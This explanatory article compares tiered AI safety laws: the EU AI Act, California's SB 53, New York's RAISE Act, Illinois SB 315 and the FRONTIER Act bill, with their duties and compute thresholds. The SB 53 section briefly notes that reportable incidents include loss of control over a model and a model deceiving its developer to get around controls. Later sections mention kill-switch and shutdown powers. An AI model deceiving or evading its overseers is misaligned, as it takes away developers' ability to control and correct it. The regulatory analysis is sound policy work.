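# Baseline and stricter tiers in safety requirements for AI developers

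## What baseline and stricter tiers are

A two-tier safety regime is a law that places one set of duties, the baseline, on every AI developer it covers and further duties on a stricter tier of developers or models. They fall into the stricter tier when they cross a measurable threshold, such as a level of annual revenue or an amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act and the laws on advanced AI that California and New York have passed since 2025 all have this structure.

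Tiers let a law place heavy requirements on the few companies whose models could do the most damage, without burdening every other developer with paperwork. But they may also weaken the baseline duties meant for everyone, because once a law allows requirements to differ, every developer has a reason to argue for the lighter set. Regulators of pollution, nuclear plants and banks faced this problem long before AI law existed, so their experience offers evidence of whether this happens.

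A hypothetical law could require every company that trains a large AI model to report serious incidents to a state office within fifteen days. Those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue would also have to pay an outside auditor to check their safety work once a year. A start-up of forty people would then have one duty, and a company above the revenue threshold would have two. The larger company would still file incident reports on the same terms as the start-up because the duties are cumulative, meaning that companies in each higher tier must also meet every duty of the tiers below it. If the larger company could replace its reports with the audit, no duty would apply to every company.

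The start-up has nobody who can investigate an incident that fast, so it asks the office for sixty days. If the office agrees, the start-up has a variance, which is permission for one regulated party to meet a different, usually weaker, requirement than its tier sets. The start-up's freedom from the audit is not a variance, because the legislature wrote it into the statute, where anyone can read it, and it covers every company under the revenue line. A variance depends on an official's judgement of one applicant, often based on facts that the applicant supplied. A law can have either tiers or variances without the other, and evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

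### What the line measures

*Drawing Lines*, a 2023 post by Rishi Bommasani for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists what tiers can be based on: properties of the developer, the resources used to build the model, the model itself as measured by tests, and the model's effect on society. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model".

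Lawmakers have mostly based tiers on resources, particularly training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The unit is the FLOP. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from a body that represents Europe's AI companies, explains it as operations per second, which is a measure of a machine's speed, but the laws count total operations, however long the training takes. Bommasani cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest publicly known figure in 2023. He saw compute as useful because people know how to measure it and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But he objected that nobody had shown that it predicts how a model does on tests for risk, let alone how the model affects society.

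In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models, and said their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. The US state laws kept the term but used compute to define it. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to. A dangerous model can fall below this threshold.

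"Capability" causes its own trouble. Model capability is what a model can do, especially what it can do that is dangerous. A developer's means are the money and staff it has for compliance, and US water law happens to call the financial part of that "economic capability". The two come apart easily. Bommasani rejected tiers by company size for this reason: young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, had built some of the most influential models, while a large firm with one narrow model in a corner of its business would draw scrutiny it had not earned. A position paper from Google, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, pulls capability and risk apart as well. A weaker model may do more harm than a stronger one if someone deploys it in a hospital, say, or releases it in a form that lets users strip out the safety filters. (The hospital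 is an added illustration; the paper speaks of high-risk areas.)

Many of the duties in later laws depend on a safety framework, which is a developer's written account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anderljung and colleagues outlined the core of one before any of these laws existed. In their outline, a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders examine the results, and uses those results to decide on release, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

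### Three meanings of cost

People who argue about tiers argue about cost, often without saying which cost.

Objections to these requirements usually concern the burden of compliance relative to the developer's means. The European AI Forum complained of higher operating costs and slower entry to the market. Stanford CRFM (2023) answered such complaints in a compromise proposal of 1 December 2023 by estimating the cost of each disclosure it suggested. Of sixteen items in a public transparency report, it rated thirteen "minimal cost" and three "some cost" (data sources, a summary of the data, and risks with their mitigations). The estimates were informal and left out legal fees, which may well be the main expense for a small company. Still, the itemized list makes it fair to ask developers which disclosures they find onerous.

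Regulators can also weigh a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents. Suppose an audit costs 2 million dollars and cuts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 10 million dollars, so the audit is worth five times its price no matter who pays. A start-up with 3 million dollars in the bank may still be unable to afford it, so it has a strong case for relief based on the burden of compliance, but none based on the harm prevented.

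Training cost also serves as a threshold. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. This figure is related to both compliance burden and harm, though it measures neither, because a developer that spends this much has money and the resulting model is probably among the more capable ones. Stanford CRFM relied on this connection when it proposed duties for "high-impact" models. It could not estimate what the duties would cost, but argued that the amount would be small compared with the cost of building such a model. That seems right about affordability, but it doesn't show whether the duties would prevent enough harm to justify them.

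### How tiers entered AI law

In June 2023 the European Parliament settled on a draft of the AI Act that imposed duties on every foundation model. The Parliament, the member states' governments in the Council, and the Commission then negotiated behind closed doors. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relied on a newsletter's account, the Commission suggested two tiers at the session of 2 and 3 October. Spain, then chairing the Council, developed the idea into three tiers: transparency requirements for all foundation models, further requirements for "very capable" ones above a compute threshold, and a separate tier for general-purpose systems with very many users.

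Google's paper from that month argues against sorting developers by compute or number of users. Two developers can spend the same FLOP while one cleans its data and tests throughout and the other does neither. Small models such as Mistral 7B had also performed surprisingly well for their size. User counts have a similar problem, since a system with few users can have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google preferred to test what a model does, much as crash tests do for cars, but conceded that such tests were not yet established. This is a good objection to compute as a measure of risk, but it was also convenient in 2023, because relying on tests that did not yet exist would have put no developer in the stricter tier.

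In its paper, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for widely used systems. It accepted an extra tier for foundation models, provided that performance decided who was in it, and wanted to leave the details to voluntary codes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigated the lobbying, reports in *Byte by byte* (2023) that Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models instead.

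The European AI Forum and the German developer Aleph Alpha wanted a model's tier to depend on its openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide for users would have only the baseline duties. Developers of closed models would also need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

On 10 November the talks broke down over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risk lies in applications of AI rather than in the technology. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They opposed two tiers, even though the heavier duties would have fallen mostly on non-European companies, as Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the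 EU AI Act at risk* points out. The joint paper doesn't explain why they rejected tiers, but according to a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), their reason was that rules binding only the big providers might make customers trust the smaller European ones less, so the same rules should bind everyone. This reasoning supports a strong common baseline, but the three governments wanted the baseline to carry no penalties at first.

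The December 2023 deal on the EU's AI Act kept the tiers. The Council's press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), describes transparency duties for all foundation models and a stricter regime for "high impact" ones. In the Act as adopted, the stricter tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page on the official AI Act site, explains that the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission can also designate models itself.

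In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. A later administration rescinded the order. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to keep the power to change both the metric and the number. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in 2026. Both state laws use the order's 10^26 FLOP threshold to decide which developers are covered. The stricter tier applies to "large frontier developers", which are covered developers that also meet a size test,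 such as 500 million dollars in annual revenue.

So the American stricter tier is defined by a property of the company, an approach Bommasani advised against in 2023, though it applies only to companies that have already passed a compute threshold. The compute threshold that brings a developer under the American baseline is also ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its stricter tier.

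### How a baseline can weaken

A baseline can weaken because someone loosens its wording, the law covers fewer parties, or nobody enforces the duty. The 2023 negotiations include an example of each.

A small change in wording can weaken a requirement. Parliament's draft required developers to explain why any remaining risk "cannot be mitigated". Stanford CRFM's compromise changed this to why such risks "are not mitigated", and its drafters openly noted that this was weaker. A developer could meet the new wording by explaining that mitigation was expensive. The law firm Taylor Wessing judged in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the Commission's November compromise kept the tiers but weakened regulation overall.

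A law can cover fewer developers even if the wording of its duties stays the same. In a position paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked that the Act's rules on foundation models focus "only on the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory read this as a request to exempt all less powerful models, and it is hard to read it otherwise. The Future Society, a policy group, estimated that about ten providers would then have qualified for the top category. Under Microsoft's version, the stricter tier would have been the only one, and providers outside it would have had no duties.

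The joint paper by France, Germany and Italy offers an example of a duty without enforcement. Every developer would have had to publish a model card, a short document on what a model can do and where its limits lie, but there would have been no sanctions at first. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule can be mandatory without sanctions. He is a little unfair to the paper, which would have let the authorities publicise suspected violations and allowed for later penalties if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches. But those penalties could have come only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and the paper gave no length for either.

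None of this shows that tiers cause the weakening. Parliament's June draft would have made every provider of a foundation model account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. By December, the common duties had narrowed to transparency, and the heavier ones applied only to high-impact models. One could argue that tiers gave negotiators a respectable way to remove a duty from most developers. One could also argue that, because three large governments wanted codes of conduct for everyone, the risk duties might have been dropped altogether without a stricter tier to settle on. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* gives the second argument some support, since it places the deal near the Commission's attempted compromise between Spain's tiers and those codes. Both accounts fit the events, and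 there is no way to know how the talks would have gone without tiers.

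## What existing laws require in each tier

California's SB 53 is the best example of how duties divide between tiers, because lawmakers in New York, Illinois and Washington have borrowed from it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### What every frontier developer owes in California

A frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these seven items concerns danger, and a start-up could cover them all in half a page.

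SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

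The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.

Finally, the baseline protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. It also may not punish them for doing so. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the testing organisation METR's guide for laboratory staff, that an older state law protects every California employee who reports a legal violation. Staff outside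 the risk team therefore have some protection too.

### What California adds for large developers

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors, how they protect unreleased model weights, and how they handle risks from using their own models internally. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

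Developers in the stricter tier must also include in their transparency reports summaries of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. Internal use matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

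Finally, a large developer must give its risk staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. Kodama and Chen's summary assigns this duty to frontier developers in general, but the statutory text quoted in their footnote limits it to large ones.

Under SB 53, every large frontier developer is also a frontier developer, so these duties are cumulative even though the law has no separate clause making them so.

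### Three baseline duties without a fine

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the text AGORA reproduces, the penalty applies to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The law has no equivalent penalty for other frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident violates the law but faces no fine under it.

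SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers that violate its rules on transparency reports, incident reports or false statements. But employees can enforce the whistleblower rules in court against any frontier developer. Judges can issue injunctions and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. An engineer at a small frontier developer therefore has strong protection when she reports a hidden incident to the attorney general, but the attorney general can't seek a penalty for it under SB 53.

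California's attorney general may still be able to sue a small developer for violating SB 53 under the state's general unfair-competition law, which covers business practices that violate other laws. SB 53 expressly preserves existing remedies. The developer would presumably argue that the legislature chose to fine only large developers, and it isn't clear who would win.

The legislature says in its findings that it treats small companies more leniently to avoid burdening those "behind the frontier". It also concedes that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. But a company that has trained a model above the compute threshold is not behind the frontier as the law uses the term. This gap probably affects few companies today, since most that can pay for such a training run also have large revenues, but it would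 grow if training became cheaper. The baseline is weak here because enforcement is lacking, a direct result of how the legislature drew the tiers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it binds no one as of December 2026. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and their safety frameworks must be more detailed. The shorter deadline strengthens a duty that belongs to the baseline in California's model, while the requirement for more detail applies to large developers. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and they face fines of up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones.

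The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have violated this rule even if it had completed all the required paperwork. The final amendments removed the rule, and the amended act follows California's approach of requiring publication and reporting.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, goes further than either on verification. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California requires only that a framework describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties, which a company could satisfy by describing very little. Under the Illinois law, someone outside the company must examine its records, even if the company would not have chosen an outside review.

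*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the thinking behind California's version. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, and it lets public bodies check their claims. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says that SB 53 will not and should not be the last word. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the disclosures containing evidence. California's baseline report contains almost none, so the state will learn about risk almost entirely from large developers, apart from an occasional incident report from a smaller one.

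### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides its duties differently. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model and has four main requirements:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
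- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Apart from cooperating with the authorities, the only duties that apply to every provider are the copyright policy and the training summary, which have little to do with catastrophic accidents.

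Article 55 adds to the duties in Article 53 for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The open-source exception to the documentation duties does not apply in this tier.

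The AI Act differs most notably from the American laws on incident reporting, which is a baseline duty in California but applies only to providers of models with systemic risk under the AI Act. Because the EU's compute threshold is lower than California's, this difference doesn't by itself show that the European baseline is weaker on safety. A developer whose largest model falls between the two thresholds owes the full set of European duties and nothing under SB 53.

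A code of practice fills in the details of Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and according to Kodama and Chen the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must therefore report a theft of weights within five days even if it injures nobody, whereas SB 53 does not require a report in that case. They must also bring in independent external evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means" and can expect more requests for information from the AI Office.

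The European Commission can fine any provider of a general-purpose model, in either tier, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over these providers took effect in August 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill with three tiers instead of two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers into ordinary, "large" and "very large" tiers according to their revenue and AI spending. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules.

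Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The definition of an incident is much wider than California's and includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured. All frontier developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A small developer that reported an incident 30 days late could in theory be fined $30 million, but would owe nothing under SB 53.

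The federal baseline also requires less than it appears to in other respects. The transparency report must include every catastrophic-risk assessment of the model "conducted pursuant to" the developer's safety framework, but only large and very large developers must have a framework, so a developer in the lowest tier could truthfully report that it had made no such assessment. The ban on false statements covers only inaccuracies in the transparency report that the developer knew about, whereas SB 53's ban applies to misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them. The federal bill also contains no whistleblower protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the sponsors' earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, did include it.

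Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. They would also have to register each year, disclose their major owners, send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and hire an independent auditor annually. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would assess whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The developer would then have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

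The bill would also require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess continuously whether their framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to submit a supplementary report within a week. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

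This top-tier duty would start one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on a client. If no suitable organisation came forward, the duty would never begin. Probably for this reason, the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether a working market for IVOs exists.

Section 6 makes the duties of all three tiers cumulative, except where the bill expressly provides otherwise. The definitions would produce much the same result without this clause, as they do in California, but it prevents the likely argument that a company under continuous assessment by an IVO should be exempt from the annual audit. The assessment and the audit examine different things, and a very large developer would need both.

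| Regime | Every covered developer | Stricter tiers, in addition | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements; whistleblower protection | Published safety framework; risk-assessment summaries; quarterly reports on internal use | Framework must describe the developer's approach to third parties |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Close to California's, with a more detailed framework and registration | As in California |
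| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | Close to California's, with annual audits | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation; information for companies building on the model; copyright policy; training summary (first two not for open-source models) | Model evaluation; risk mitigation; incident reports; adequate cybersecurity | Independent evaluators, for signatories of the code of practice |
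| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no knowingly false reports | Large: framework, audit, registration, internal-use reports. Very large: continuing assessment of adequacy | Annual compliance audit for large developers; licensed IVO as well for very large ones |

### Disclosure and adequate safety

Most of these duties concern information. A developer that publishes an honest account of poor safety work has met them.

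The duty to follow a published framework is stricter, because it governs what a company does as well as what it tells people. Its weakness is that the company writes the framework. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, using five methods and outside experts, and a second promises only a short internal test. The first breaks SB 53 if it skips one of its five methods, while the second complies by running its short test. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since each added promise is another they could break. California's check on this is that anyone can read the framework, and a company that weakens it must explain why.

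In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written after Illinois had passed its law, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks inherent in frontier AI development". ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, but it gives no examples. It wants government to set the standards and, at first, to verify compliance itself, because a private market for such checks does not yet exist.

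For the American state laws the claim holds up. SB 53 comes closest in a statement of intent, which observes that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But no operative section turns this into a duty. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deploying a model, and the law requires no particular outcome from that review. New York's legislature did pass a substantive prohibition, and then the amendments took it out. (Ordinary negligence law does ask companies for reasonable care, but courts usually apply it only after someone has been harmed.)

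The EU is a harder case for ARI because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. A provider that identified a serious risk and described it fully but did nothing about it would be in breach. The article also requires cybersecurity protection to be "adequate", which is the word at issue. A provider that does not follow the code of practice must show the Commission "adequate means of compliance", and the Commission can demand further mitigation, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

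The article imposes a binding duty, although ARI could reply that it never fixes how much mitigation is enough. A public authority, not the developer, has the final say on whether the developer has met that duty. Developers still decide much of what counts as enough, because signatories to the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit not to proceed with a model that fails them. Enforcement is only a few months old, so the Commission and the courts have had little time to set a firmer standard. ARI was writing about American policy, and its claim is true of American AI statutes but not of all existing law.

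The FRONTIER Act comes close to imposing an adequacy requirement. IVOs would judge whether very large developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks. A developer that receives a poor assessment would have to respond in writing, publish a redacted version of the report and send its response to the Under Secretary. The bill would fine developers that fail to hire an IVO, refuse it access or don't answer its reports, but it has no express fine for failing the assessment or not making the recommended corrections.

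An IVO normally loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, but it keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the corrections. This exception suggests that the drafters expected some developers not to make corrections, yet the bill sets no explicit penalty for those developers.

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. This power would apply to frontier developers in every tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the penalty for defying such an order at up to 10 million dollars per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations. The bill leaves the wide range of cases between an inadequate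 safeguard and an imminent catastrophe to publicity and to regulations not yet written. The Under Secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, so they could close this gap in the statutory text.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these requirements by 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

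The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The three tiers described above come from the July bill and may change.

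The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has a single tier. It would cover only operators that meet thresholds for both training cost and revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These operators would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

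Anthropic has circulated a private draft that also drops the lower tier. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind the draft as covering only the largest developers. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Smaller frontier developers would have no obligations under such a law, which is simpler than a weak baseline but probably worse for the public.

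Two other proposals would come closer to requiring adequate safety, so the part of ARI's claim about proposals is out of date. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published a framework on 1 October for a National AI Charter Act. Under it, every AI company would need a public charter to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would charter the most valuable companies, and a new federal authority would charter the rest. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear which companies its baseline would cover.

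Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the other proposal on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The proposal goes well beyond the powers in Anthropic's draft bill. It is an outline without statutory text, as is the plan for bipartisan safety legislation that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced on 19 November with Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

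Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers.

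## Who falls in the stricter tier

Most of the duties that bear on catastrophic risk belong to the stricter tier, so the tests for who falls in it matter about as much as the duties themselves. Lawmakers have used four tests: the amount of computing used to build a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, and an official's decision about a particular model. All four are proxies for danger, and they fail in different ways.

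### Training compute

The usual way to estimate training compute in advance is to multiply the model's number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the EU's threshold for the stricter tier, but only a little more than a third of California's threshold for being covered at all.

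The EU also has a lower threshold, for its baseline tier. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and generates text, images or video. That is a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP baseline threshold in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one of $500 million in annual revenue, but the bill failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

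Rijo cites a June 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. He says only that "far fewer" reach 10^26. Both numbers have surely grown since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A fixed threshold that covers only a few models when a legislature adopts it will cover many more within a few years.

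*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that compute is a weak measure because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A definition that relies on two layers of proxy can easily drift from its purpose.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this drift has already begun. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation on each question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Training compute doesn't include the extra computation used to answer each question, or reflect the effect of running a hundred small models together on one task.

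Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold also depends on which computing is counted. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on text and then refines it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that this later stage made up 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute in 2025. At 15 per cent, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, and the developer is over the American threshold only because of the refinement. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the later stage, but they leave other questions open, such as whether to include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computing that another model used to write training data. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about which models exceed it.

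California has tried to avoid covering either too few models or too many. According to Bullock and colleagues, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, however little computing it took. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature dropped this clause and added a training cost of 100 million dollars as a second condition. The dropped clause would have covered dangerous models even if better methods made them cheap to train, whereas the cost condition would have exempted any model whose training cost fell below the threshold. SB 53 includes neither the performance clause nor the cost condition.

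### The EU's presumption and official designation

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider may argue in the same notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the provider carries the burden of proof. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not well enough supported, the model stays in the stricter tier.

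A plausible case would be a model trained inefficiently with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that does worse on standard tests than several models below the compute threshold. A right of rebuttal suits that model's developer much better than the developer of a strong model, because it is hard to show that a strong model is harmless when the tests for danger are unsettled.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation. Bullock and colleagues note that 10^25 FLOP is sufficient but not necessary for the EU's stricter tier, whereas the interim threshold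 in President Biden's executive order was both sufficient and necessary for general-purpose models.

Of the four tests, only designation can put a cheap, obscure but dangerous model in the stricter tier, and someone has to notice the model first. The Commission can ask providers in the baseline tier for technical documentation, but providers of open-source models, which outsiders can most easily alter, are exempt from preparing it. The Commission must also be willing to act despite resistance, since any provider it singles out has strong reason to fight the designation.

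American law has no equivalent. SB 53 gives no official the power to place a single model in a tier, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions rely entirely on numerical thresholds. The July text from the U.S. House would let the Under Secretary raise those thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

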